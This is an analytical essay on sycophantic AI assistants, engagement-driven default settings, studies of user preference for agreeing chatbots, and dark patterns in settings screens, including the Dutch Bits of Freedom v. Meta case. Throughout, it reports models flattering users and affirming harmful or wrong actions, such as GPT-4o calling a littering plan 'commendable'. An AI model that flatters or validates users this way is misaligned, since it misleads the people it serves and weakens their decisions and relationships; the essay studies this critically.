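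OpenAI's next step is a clearer case of tolerating sycophancy. It restored a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding, so the motive was capability, not engagement. GG was the default again until August, when OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating.

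OpenAI also responded to sycophancy by promising users more control. In its first account, the company wrote that "a single default can't capture every preference" and announced that people would be able to choose from several default personalities. This choice helps users who disliked being flattered, but it also lets those who enjoyed the flattery keep it, even though they got bad advice.

By the time OpenAI introduced the new personalities in November, it had another reason to offer them. Some users had found GPT-5 cold, and some wanted GPT-4o back. In October, Turley told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to the memo with the 5 per cent goal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries conclude that OpenAI hopes the choice of personality will keep people coming back. This motive gives the company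 a stake in which options people pick, but it doesn't prove that the menu is bad, since a settings menu can both serve users and raise engagement.

### The router and the default for free users

In December 2025, OpenAI changed a default that affected the speed and quality of answers, though not how agreeable they were. GPT-5 had launched that August with a router, which sent each question either to a fast, cheap model or to a slower reasoning model that works through a problem before answering. Most people do not know which model suits which question, and the router chose for them.

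Altman said soon after the launch that the router raised the use of reasoning models from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent of free users, and from 7 to 24 per cent of Plus subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* repeats these figures in its summary of a WIRED report. At least 6 in every 100 free users and 17 in every 100 Plus subscribers therefore seem to have used a reasoning model only because the software picked it for them. But this was not an experiment. OpenAI replaced its models at the same time, and the publicity may have led more people to try reasoning themselves.

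On 11 December OpenAI removed the router for free users and Go subscribers. It gave the reason in its *ChatGPT release notes*: "To maximize choice, free users will now use GPT-5.2 Instant by default". Instant was the fast model, and users who wanted reasoning could "still" select Thinking from a menu. The word "still" implies that the option already existed, so the change removed automatic switching without adding anything to the menu. OpenAI could fairly reply that users make a choice when they select Thinking themselves, but not when the router redirects their question. But if free users behaved as they had before August, fewer than one in 100 would select Thinking.

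An unnamed source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily active users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. If so, OpenAI changed a default to protect engagement and described the change as a gain in choice. But the claim rests on one source, and other explanations fit the facts.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the new default to cost, and Gizmodo expects many free users never to check which model they are using. OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers, whose fees help cover the cost of reasoning. This supports Gizmodo's explanation, but it also fits a concern for speed if paying users are more willing to wait for a better answer. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. An internal memo earlier that month had called for improvements to ChatGPT's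 speed, reliability and personalization, AP reported. In January 2026 OpenAI also shortened the default thinking time of its reasoning model, saying it had "observed users prefer faster responses", but shorter thinking saves money too.

Engagement, cost and speed all favoured the same default, so we cannot tell from the decision which of them led to it. An assistant's autonomy settings might be easier to interpret, because agreeing with users and challenging them need not differ much in speed or cost. If a company still chose the agreeable default, engagement and a sincere belief that users prefer it would be more likely explanations.

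The default affected safety as well as waiting times, because the router had sent messages that showed signs of psychological distress to models better able to handle them. OpenAI justified the loss of this safeguard by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant now scored better on safety tests. Free users who stayed with the default were unlikely to know about this trade-off.

### Reasons to offer a more challenging assistant

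Flattery can make users lose trust in a company. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, warns that sycophancy "erodes trust", as Fortune noted during the rollback. In the example, the agreeable default adds one active day a month for each of 60 million people. If one in twelve of them eventually abandons the assistant because its praise misled her, the company loses the entire gain. The remaining 55 million people, at 12 days each, produce 660 million active days a month, the same as 60 million people at 11 days each. A one-month test would record the extra days but miss most of the departures.

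However, the risk of losing users' trust deters companies from obvious flattery more than from subtle flattery, because users can lose trust over bad advice only if they find out it was bad. HH lasted a few days because it was absurd and people shared the results. GG, which Altman also thought too sycophantic, stayed for months.

Business customers value correct work, and the manager who pays for the assistant is often not the person it flatters. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) appeals to these customers by citing Enterprise users who say that AI saves them 40 to 60 minutes a day. An assistant that approved a faulty financial model would soon become a liability, so the company has a reason to build models that can disagree. Consumers may benefit from those models too, but the company could still make the default franker for businesses than for consumers. Microsoft's claim that Real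 Talk was meant to improve engagement suggests that some consumers also want disagreement.

The risk of lawsuits gives a company strong reasons to prevent the gravest harms, but weaker reasons to prevent lesser ones. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, including one from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before his death. After they sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations, and it later added parental alerts and other protections. Someone who loses her savings on a café would find it harder to show that the assistant caused her loss, and the company could point out that she had chosen the Supportive setting. Regulators can act before a customer is harmed, and a rule about misleading settings screens could cover cases that would never come to court.

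OpenAI's remedy in its first account was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would correct for answers that please at first and annoy later, and some of its later changes fit that aim. In March 2026, it cut back on teasers such as "You'll never believe…" in ChatGPT's responses, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. It also promised after the rollback to treat behavior problems, including those of personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good. This commitment is more important because satisfaction has the same weakness as renewals, in that a user can be satisfied for years with advice that has served her badly.

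A company also cannot assume that people who return more often are better off. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. MIT Media Lab cautions that such correlations do not establish causes, and lonely people may turn to a chatbot more. Still, a count of active days does not distinguish a lonely person's nightly conversations from a student's daily revision.

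## What people prefer when offered agreement or challenge

The invented figures in the last section depend on the assumption that people return more often to an assistant that agrees with them. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption on real chatbots, so their findings apply more directly to AI assistants than experiments on organ donation or pensions do. But they did not test a settings screen. In most of the experiments they assigned each person a chatbot, and people chose for themselves in only a few.

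### Enjoyment and effort

In October 2026, Hall and Hart published an experiment in *Computers in Human Behavior* in which 438 people each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One affirmed the user's thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article about the experiment, gives the direction of the results but not their size. People who talked to the affirming chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. People who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer replies that developed their thoughts further. Hall and Hart treat those replies as a sign of harder thinking.

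Which chatbot is better therefore depends on whether the measure is enjoyment or learning. The only question on the café user's onboarding screen was how the assistant should respond to her. On her first day, she doesn't yet have a plan that could be wrong, so she can probably imagine an enjoyable conversation more easily than a useful objection.

People can feel they have learned something without having learned it, though, and a person who meets an objection may write more just because she has to defend herself. Hall and Hart did not measure whether anyone later made a better decision about the relationship, and each person had only one conversation.

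The unmodified chatbot had much the same effect as the affirming one on liking, enjoyment and effort. If other assistants resemble it, users who never open the settings already have something close to a low-challenge setting. Choosing "Supportive" would then change little, and only "Critical" would make the assistant behave differently.

### How often assistants take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, compared chatbots with people. It measured how often each of 11 models affirmed what a user had done or proposed to do, using three kinds of material. About 3,000 items were general requests for advice. Another 2,000 were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all of them cases where the community had ruled against the poster. The remaining 6,500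 or so were statements describing harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

The models affirmed the user in 51 per cent of the Reddit disputes and 47 per cent of the harmful cases. One Reddit user, for example, had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. According to The Decoder, a person explained in the top-voted reply that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

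Cheng and colleagues write that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, but the gap is in percentage points. Humans affirmed the action in 39 per cent of the general advice questions. The paper's chart for those questions gives each model's difference from the human rate, and the average difference is 48, so the models affirmed the user about 87 per cent of the time. The Reddit posts confirm this reading, because the human rate there is zero and the models' figure of 51 cannot be a percentage increase from zero. The headline figure of 49 appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* read it as a relative increase, saying a chatbot is "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm the user's point of view, which would put the models at about 58 per cent on the general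 advice questions.

Affirming a user isn't always sycophancy, since many people who ask for advice have done nothing wrong. The Reddit disputes are better evidence because they come with an outside verdict, though only from one online community. The researchers found much the same when they used the judgments of paid online participants instead. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not describe current assistants.

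The same team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how agreement affects the person who receives it. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute that Reddit users had judged against them, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who talked to the agreeing chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the disagreeing one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In an exploratory analysis of messages that participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent apologized or admitted fault after a disagreeing reply, compared with 50 per cent after an agreeing one.

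People nevertheless rated the agreeing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and trusted the chatbot's competence and integrity more. They also rated their likelihood of returning 13 per cent higher. This is the best experimental evidence so far that agreement brings people back, but it measures only what people intended at the end of one conversation. In the invented example, the agreeable setting raised use from 11 days a month to 12, about 9 per cent. An increase of that size seems plausible, but only a company that has tried both settings on its users would know.

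One of the experiments varied the tone of the reply, from warm and humanlike to neutral and machinelike, separately from whether the reply took the user's side. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends. Turning down ChatGPT's warmth control may therefore not weaken the influence of its agreement.

These experiments compared approval with disapproval. They had no neutral condition because people tended to read neutral replies as tacit approval. The results could therefore mean that people like agreement, or that they dislike a chatbot that scolds them. The difference matters to companies because a setting that questions users without condemning them might lose far fewer people than the 13 per cent figure suggests.

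### When people choose for themselves

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, came closer to testing an autonomy setting. They asked 500 people to describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three chatbots, labelled only Models A, B and C. One agreed with the user and supported her views, one stayed impartial and offered several perspectives, and one questioned her views and made counterarguments. All three ran on the same model with the same instructions about tone. When asked which chatbot they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6 per cent of participants chose the agreeing one, compared with the third expected by chance.

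People actively chose a chatbot after some experience with each one, with no default or flattering label, so most of the steering described earlier did not affect their choice. This is good evidence that many people like agreement. But 227 of the 500 people preferred one of the other chatbots, so a company that preselected Supportive for everyone would give nearly half of them a chatbot that wasn't their first choice.

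People who chose the agreeing chatbot were especially likely to say it understood them best. They were also more likely than people who chose the challenging chatbot to say their choice was the easiest to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often called its advice the most objective. A setting named "Understanding" might therefore attract people who would be put off by one named "Agrees with you", even if both behaved identically.

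Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering personality or style options is unlikely to be enough to prevent the harms of sycophancy, because most people still pick the sycophantic chatbot when they have alternatives. That seems right about the majority, but the minority does benefit from having a choice. Three short exchanges about a personal matter also may not predict what people would want for a month of work and everyday questions.

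*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports a similar preference in politics, from three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed subjects such as gun control with chatbots. People consistently preferred chatbots that shared their views, and brief conversations with these chatbots left them holding those views more strongly and with more certainty. Chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the agreeing chatbots because the chatbots validated them, but the one-sided facts hardened their views. An assistant could in principle validate users without slanting the facts.

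### Revealed and considered preferences

In economics, a person's revealed preference is what her choices show she wants. Her considered preference is what she would want after experience and reflection. The two can differ, as when someone finishes a bag of crisps and wishes she hadn't opened it.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, models the gap between how much people use online media and how much they benefit from it. Each user in the model has an impulsive system, which continues whenever the next item is tempting, and a reflective system, which weighs continuing against other uses of the time. The company wants its users to be better off but can observe only how much they use the product, so it can harm them by mistake even when its interests match theirs.

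A simplified version shows how this might work for an assistant. Suppose a conversation contains N useful replies, each worth 3 units to the user and taking 1 unit of her time. Once these run out, she is tempted with probability p to read one more pleasant but worthless reply, then with the same probability to read another, and so on. On average she reads p / (1 − p) extra replies, each taking 1 unit of her time.

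*replies read = N + p / (1 − p)*

*net value to the user = 2N − p / (1 − p)*

| Version of the assistant | N | p | Replies read | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| More useful | 13 | 0.5 | 14 | 25 |
| More tempting | 5 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |

The second and third versions look equally successful to a company that counts replies, but the user gains far more from the second. If the company raised p to 0.92, the average number of extra replies would reach 11.5 and the conversation would leave the user worse off. A user who understood her own habits would then do best to stop using the assistant completely. In Kleinberg and his colleagues' full model, engagement also rises steadily until the user suddenly quits.

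Agreement could affect N or p. Encouragement raises N if it helps an anxious person finish a job application, and praise raises p if it keeps her chatting afterwards.

A settings menu has an advantage here because it lets users choose in advance, when they have time to reflect. The café user might choose Critical on a calm Sunday because she knows she is too fond of praise. If she switches back to Supportive on a bad Tuesday night, the company has two conflicting choices from her, and the later one isn't necessarily the better guide. She may have learned that criticism doesn't help her, or she may just want to feel better before bed.

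The model assumes that the reflective system knows what is good for the user, so it can't show whether people would choose challenge on reflection. Asking them straight after a conversation may not show this either. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example if the assistant called a user's partner toxic and wrote the message ending the relationship. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially distorting conversations more often than to others. Their approval fell below the usual level when there were signs that they had acted on Claude's judgments or scripts, but it stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs.

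This pattern fits the earlier point that users lose trust over bad advice only if they find out it was bad. The café user's approval in her third week is therefore weak evidence of what she would prefer on reflection.

### Whether users would revise an agreeable setting

Even if the café user would prefer Critical on reflection, her current setting may affect whether she ever considers it. Cheng and colleagues found that agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, yet participants frequently described the agreeing chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Participants in the political experiments likewise saw agreeing chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased. A user who thinks an agreeing chatbot is impartial has no obvious reason to look for a more critical setting.

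Friends and relatives might offer the criticism that an agreeable assistant leaves out. Ibrahim and colleagues found that after one conversation with a chatbot that agreed with them, people felt less need to talk the problem through with someone close to them than people who had used a neutral chatbot did. They also expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them. Both effects were small, at 0.26 and 0.18 standard deviations.

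The team then followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations each, and the researchers chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. People with the agreeing chatbot felt more understood from the start than people with the neutral one, and this feeling grew faster, even though the chatbot remembered nothing between conversations. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They were also a little less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

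An assistant that remembers its user might strengthen this effect. Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* describes research in which storing details about a user during long conversations made a chatbot more likely to mirror that user's views. An assistant set to be mildly agreeable could then become more so without anyone changing the setting.

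Other results from the three-week trial count against a strong version of this worry. People with the agreeing chatbot spent as much time with others as people with the neutral one, and were no less intellectually humble and no more certain of their views. How good they felt after a conversation stayed flat or declined slightly over the weeks, so they did not come to enjoy the agreement more. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups, so there is no sign that the challenging chatbot drove people away, though all participants were paid to stay.

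Jon Elster's work on adaptive preferences can help us think about a user who has grown used to agreement. *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. A preference is adaptive when it shifts to fit what the person can get, through a process she does not notice or control. This differs from deliberately learning to be content with what one has, and from learning by experience, as when someone tries two cities and finds that she likes one better. An adaptive preference tends to reverse when the person's options change, while a preference based on experience of both options tends to last.

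An agreeable setting doesn't fit this definition exactly, since Critical remains one tap away. A closer fit would be a Copilot user who decided, after Microsoft withdrew Real Talk, that she had never wanted an assistant that argues. But a user can also adapt to an option that she could easily leave. After a year on Supportive, she may compare every other manner with the one she knows, find it cold, and conclude that she is simply a person who doesn't like criticism. (Whether a preference formed in this way is autonomous is something that theories of autonomy answer differently.)

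No published study seems to have measured whether people on an agreeable setting later change it. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest, but the people in their three-week trial could not switch, and those who could choose did so only once. Elster's distinction suggests an experiment in which a company randomly assigns new users to an agreeable or a challenging setting for three months, then shows everyone both options with neither preselected. If, for example, 70 per cent of those who started with the agreeable setting then chose the agreeable setting, but only 40 per cent of those who started with the challenging one did, the starting point would have shifted the choices of 30 users in every 100.

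That result alone would not show whether users had adapted to their setting or did not know what the other one was like. To find out, the company could give everyone a month on the setting they had not tried and ask again. If the two groups then made similar choices, inexperience would explain most of the original gap. If each group came to favour the setting it had used most recently, its preferences would be adaptive in roughly Elster's sense, and the company could not learn from either set of answers what these users want independently of what it gives them.

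### Users who want reassurance

Wanting reassurance is not necessarily a mistake. In *I thought AI's constant praise was annoying*, Caddy (2026) describes meeting people who love their chatbot's encouragement. One called it sycophantic but said "it gives me dopamine hits". That person recognizes the flattery and likes it anyway, so better information would not change the preference. Jason Thatcher, who studies emotionally adaptive chatbots, told CU Boulder Today (2026) that people sometimes need a friend or companion and at other times a mentor or a straightforward expert. A user may also have chosen agreement after careful thought, in which case it is both her considered and her revealed preference.

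Such users want warmth, which an assistant can give without endorsing everything they do. In the experiment that varied tone and content separately, Cheng and colleagues wrote warm replies that disagreed with the user. This may be harder to do reliably in a product, because training models to sound warmer also made them agree more often with false beliefs, according to the Oxford Internet Institute (2026). So a company that offers only Supportive and Critical settings may be forcing people to choose between kindness and good advice. The company couldn't tell from their choices how many would have picked an assistant that was both kind and frank.

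When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Users who preferred GPT-4o's manner protested on Reddit and other sites, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Altman promised to let paying subscribers choose GPT-4o again, and the model returned. He said OpenAI had underestimated how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities. In an interview that month, he said some users had asked for the old manner back because nobody in their lives had ever supported them.

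The people who wanted GPT-4o preferred it even though it wasn't the company's default, and many were paying for the product. They resemble the consistent choosers in the earlier example, who pick the same setting however the company presents it. Unlike Elster's fox, which stops wanting the grapes it can't reach, they asked for GPT-4o more loudly once they couldn't have it. Inertia and clever labelling therefore can't explain every preference for an agreeable assistant.

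What they wanted is less clear. They asked for a whole model, including its writing style and familiar habits, and some missed using it for fiction or for work they had built around it. Attachment formed over months of daily use may also explain part of the protest. If so, we can infer little from the protest's strength about what the same people would have chosen at the start. Altman made a related distinction a few days after the launch, writing that he would be proud if people relied on ChatGPT heavily and made progress toward their own goals, but that it would be bad if it made them feel better while nudging them, without their knowledge, away from their longer-term well-being.

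OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after reporting that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That was still several hundred thousand people. Only paying subscribers could select the model, so the figure does not show how many others would have picked it. Presumably some of the August protesters had come to prefer its successors, while others had stopped looking for it in the menu or had left ChatGPT.

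## Dark patterns in settings screens

A default alone would not have stopped the people who asked for GPT-4o back, because they knew what they wanted. But a company can also hide an option, make it tedious to reach, or quietly undo the user's choice later. Designers call these dark patterns, interface designs that deceive, pressure or obstruct users so that they choose what serves the company. Researchers have measured their effects on cookie banners and sign-up pages, and a Dutch court has ruled on one in social media feeds. Research on chatbots is newer and mostly describes dark patterns without measuring them.

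### How a dark pattern differs from an ordinary default

In the example where 60 of every 100 users followed the default, 20 wanted the challenging setting and chose it even when the company had preselected the agreeable one. If the company moves the challenging setting three menus deep and only 5 of those 20 find it, 95 of every 100 users end up with the agreeable setting, 15 of them against their own preference.

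The company would also misread its own figures. If 20 people pick agreement and only 5 manage to pick challenge, Goldin and Reck's formula puts support for agreement at 20 / 25, or 80 per cent, when the true figure among people with a firm preference is 50 per cent. A manager who didn't know about the buried menu could sincerely report that users prefer the agreeable assistant.

Deception works differently because it can also mislead people who have no firm preference. If a screen describes the Supportive setting as "the same advice in a kinder tone" but the assistant drops its objections, the café user doesn't get what they chose.

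Definitions differ on whether a dark pattern has to be deliberate. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz, two legal scholars, reserve the term for designers who "knowingly" confuse users, obstruct their preferences or manipulate them. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, is broader. One of its recitals covers practices that distort people's choices "either on purpose or in effect", as DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025) explains. If the winning onboarding screen of the dozen in the earlier A/B test happens to hide Critical, it is a dark pattern under the EU wording even if nobody has noticed, but the scholars' definition requires the team to know.

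There is also disagreement about defaults themselves. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organization in Washington, count "Bad Defaults" as a dark pattern, meaning preselected settings that favour the platform over the user. On that view, a preselected Supportive button could be a dark pattern even with Critical right beside it. The narrower usage is more helpful here. Someone who dislikes a visible default can change it with one tap, and a law or design rule that treated every self-serving default like a hidden menu would have trouble saying what a company may preselect at all. (A default can still be unfair without being a dark pattern.)

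### The main kinds on the café user's screen

Colin Gray and colleagues sort dark patterns into five categories: interface interference, forced action, sneaking, nagging and obstruction. They had websites and apps in mind, but each category has a counterpart in an assistant's settings.

The company could hide an option. The café user's onboarding screen might show a cheerful description of the Supportive option and a large Continue button. To find the Critical option, she would have to press the assistant's logo, which doesn't look like a button. She would not think she had refused Critical, because she would not know it was there.

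A settings screen can also show both options but make one path longer. Choosing Supportive might take one tap, while choosing Critical takes the user through four screens with a description, a warning, a question about her reasons and a confirmation. If one in ten of the people who reach each screen gives up there, about a third never get to Critical. Extra steps can be legitimate, such as a confirmation before a setting that a distressed person might find brutal. A warning that appears only before Critical is more suspicious, because Supportive has risks too.

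Shaming labels pressure users by making them say something slightly unpleasant about themselves to get the assistant they want. For example, the button for the Critical setting might read "No thanks, I don't need encouragement" instead of "Critical". A company that wanted more people to choose Critical could label the other button "I can't handle the truth".

Repeated prompts wear people down. Suppose a user chooses Critical, and every two weeks the assistant asks whether she would like to try a friendlier style, with the answers "Yes" and "Not now". If she has a 5 per cent chance of tapping "Yes" each time, the probability that she does so within a year is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or about 74 per cent. Most of this comes from a design in which the prompts stop after a yes but continue after a no. A single reminder that the setting exists, like the one suggested earlier for learning what users want, doesn't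 keep asking after a no.

In a silent reset, the company undoes a user's choice of setting without telling her. She picks Critical on Sunday, and on Monday a new conversation starts in Supportive. She may not notice for weeks, because an agreeable assistant gives little sign that criticism is missing. If she does notice, she has to select Critical again every day.

A company can also remove features when users switch from a Supportive setting to a Critical one. The Critical setting might lack memory, voice or file uploads. Sometimes there is a technical reason, such as the setting running on a different model. But if the company could easily supply the features, removing them penalizes users for choosing candour. A user who then returns to Supportive may have done so only because she needed to upload a spreadsheet.

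### Experiments on consent banners and sign-up pages

Researchers have had many chances to study longer paths to refusal in cookie banners, because European law requires consent for most tracking and companies want it. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined banners built with the five most popular consent tools, on 680 of the 10,000 most visited websites in the United Kingdom. Only 11.8 per cent met minimal requirements that the researchers drew from European law.

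In one experiment, 40 people saw different designs of consent notice as they browsed. Removing the opt-out button from the first page, so that refusing took more clicks, raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. That is close to the 27 points that Jachimowicz and colleagues found for defaults in general, though 40 people are too few for a precise estimate. Whether the notice was a banner or blocked the whole page made no difference. Showing more detailed controls on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 points. An AI assistant's onboarding screen might therefore get different answers if it let users choose separately whether the assistant should praise them, point out risks and question their plans, instead of offering two buttons.

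For *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Christine Utz and colleagues showed different versions of a German website's cookie notice to more than 80,000 visitors. Highlighting the accept button or ticking boxes in advance strongly affected what people accepted. The researchers estimated that fewer than 0.1 per cent of visitors would actively agree to third-party cookies if the notice left every box unticked and asked about each purpose separately. Many people ignore such notices altogether, so this estimate doesn't show that the rest objected to the cookies. Whether a notice records these people as agreeing or refusing depends on whether its boxes were ticked in advance.

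People see cookie banners on sites they may never visit again, and most don't want to think about tracking. The café user will talk to the assistant for months, so she has more reason to look for the setting she wants. In her first minute with the product, though, she is about as impatient as anyone else.

Luguri and Strahilevitz tested several patterns at once in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). Almost 2,000 Americans answered questions about privacy and then received an offer of an identity-protection service, free at first, then paid. A control group could simply accept or decline. In the mild version, the buttons were "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options", and to decline, people had to select a statement that they did not want to protect their data or credit history. The aggressive version added screens about identity theft that people could not skip until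 a timer ran out, followed by a confusingly worded question.

In the control group, 11.3 per cent accepted, compared with 25.8 per cent of those shown the mild version and 41.9 per cent of those shown the aggressive one. Since the researchers assigned the versions at random, the mild patterns led about 15 more people in every 100 to accept, and the aggressive ones about 31 more. The mild version has the same "(recommended)" label as the café user's screen, but the researchers combined it with a hidden refusal option and a shaming statement, so we can't tell from this result what the label does alone.

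People who saw the aggressive version were noticeably angrier, while the mild version caused no measurable backlash. A company that cares about its reputation therefore has reason to avoid countdown timers, but much less reason to avoid a grey "Other options" link. The mild version also worked better on people with less education. In a second experiment, which tested the patterns separately, hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were especially effective. The price of the service mattered little.

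*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit that found at least one dark pattern in 95 per cent of popular mobile apps, with an average of seven per app. These figures depend on the audit's definition of a dark pattern, and an app with seven minor annoyances may do less harm than one with a single well-hidden setting.

### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

The best legal test of a silent reset concerns Facebook and Instagram. Their owner, Meta, orders posts using a profile it builds of each user. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to also offer an option that does not use profiling. Article 27(3) requires them to let people choose between the options directly and easily on the screen where the posts appear, and Article 25 prohibits designs that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially distort their decisions.

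Meta offered a chronological feed, but users who selected it were returned to the profiled feed after they closed the app or visited another section. Golunova (2025) reports in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right* that Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, and other European organizations complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025. Then the Dutch government fell, and a national election was set for 29 October. In *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement* (Jahangir, 2025), Rejo Zenger of Bits of Freedom said the group could not wait for Brussels, so it asked the Amsterdam District Court for a fast preliminary ruling.

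An Amsterdam court issued its order against Meta on 2 October 2025, after examining the apps screen by screen. CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* summarizes the results. Instagram's home page passed on iPhones and on the web, where people could switch feeds directly, but failed on Android, where the switch was hidden behind the logo. Facebook users had to go through a menu to find chronological posts. Facebook had no option without profiling for Reels, its short videos, and the court did not accept a search page as a substitute. The comment sections passed.

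The court treated the reset as a dark pattern under Article 25. The judge reasoned that someone who deliberately selects the chronological feed does not decide to leave it by opening another section or restarting the app. The judge also found it plausible that having to choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes users' autonomy. That was enough for a preliminary ruling, but it does not show how many people gave up reselecting the feed.

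The court ordered Meta to keep the feed chosen by users in the Netherlands when they moved around the app or reopened it. It also ordered Meta to make the option without profiling directly and easily accessible to them on the screens where it was not. Meta had two weeks to comply, after which it would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day it did not fully do so, up to €5 million. The court refused to make Meta label screens as "Profiled" or add pop-ups with further explanations.

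Neither order changed the default, so a user in Amsterdam who has never changed the setting still gets the profiled feed. Zenger said his group did not consider that feed inherently bad. The court protected only people who had chosen a different feed or might choose one if they could find the option.

Bits of Freedom (2025), the claimant, attributed the design to Meta's interest in a feed where it can show more advertisements based on people's interests and behavior. The court did not need to establish a motive to find a dark pattern. The group also objected that people who picked the chronological feed lost direct access to their messages, a clear example of the lost-features pattern. The judge did not rule on this objection because the group had not asked for a specific order about it.

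Meta argued publicly that it had already made substantial changes to comply with the law and had told Dutch users how to avoid personalization. AFP's *Meta must ease access to non-profiled timeline* (2025) reports that the company also wanted the European Commission to handle the issue, arguing that rulings by national courts would threaten the EU's single market. The first argument doesn't address the complaint about resets, since users who know how to change their feed can still tire of doing it every morning. The second is about who should decide. Zenger replied that national courts, national regulators and the Commission can all enforce the act without waiting for one another.

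Meta argued in court that any measures should apply only until the election, and also that the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri points out in *Ineffective by design* that the two arguments together would have left Meta with nothing to do. On appeal, Meta asked for time until the end of January 2026, saying that the work affected core systems and that Apple and Google had to approve the new apps. On 28 October, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) partly accepted this and suspended enforcement until 31 December. The old design was therefore still in place on 29 October, when the election that had made the case urgent was held.

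One working day before the appeal hearing, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the law, so the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) did not re-examine whether the reset was a dark pattern. The court mainly considered whether the case had been urgent, and ruled on 10 March 2026 that it had. Meta said it still disagreed with the finding and would contest it in full proceedings. The finding under Article 25 therefore stands, but it rests on one preliminary ruling, and no higher court has examined its substance.

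The court decided one design question, in Meta's favour. Bits of Freedom had argued that a small "v" next to "For You" on Instagram did not make it clear enough that people could switch. The court said the symbol is commonly used for drop-down menus and that users would probably understand it. The complaint about lost features failed again for the same procedural reason.

The court also raised the limit on penalties from €5 million to €10 million, and rejected a request for €100 million. The new limit is the most Meta could owe, though some reports made it sound like a fine. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach it after 100 days of non-compliance rather than 50. Meta told the court that it had made the changes on 6 January, but that about 4 per cent of users would not see them until mid-March while it looked for bugs. Meta would owe €7.4 million if a court counted every day until 15 March,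 and at most €600,000 if it counted only the days up to 6 January.

Bits of Freedom was still discussing the timing with Meta in August. In Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), Zenger writes that Meta now seems to comply with all the orders and has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. He adds that compliance was hard to check because Meta often runs A/B tests, so when a tester saw the old design, it could have been an experiment, a bug, or a refusal to comply. Anyone auditing an assistant's onboarding would have the same problem.

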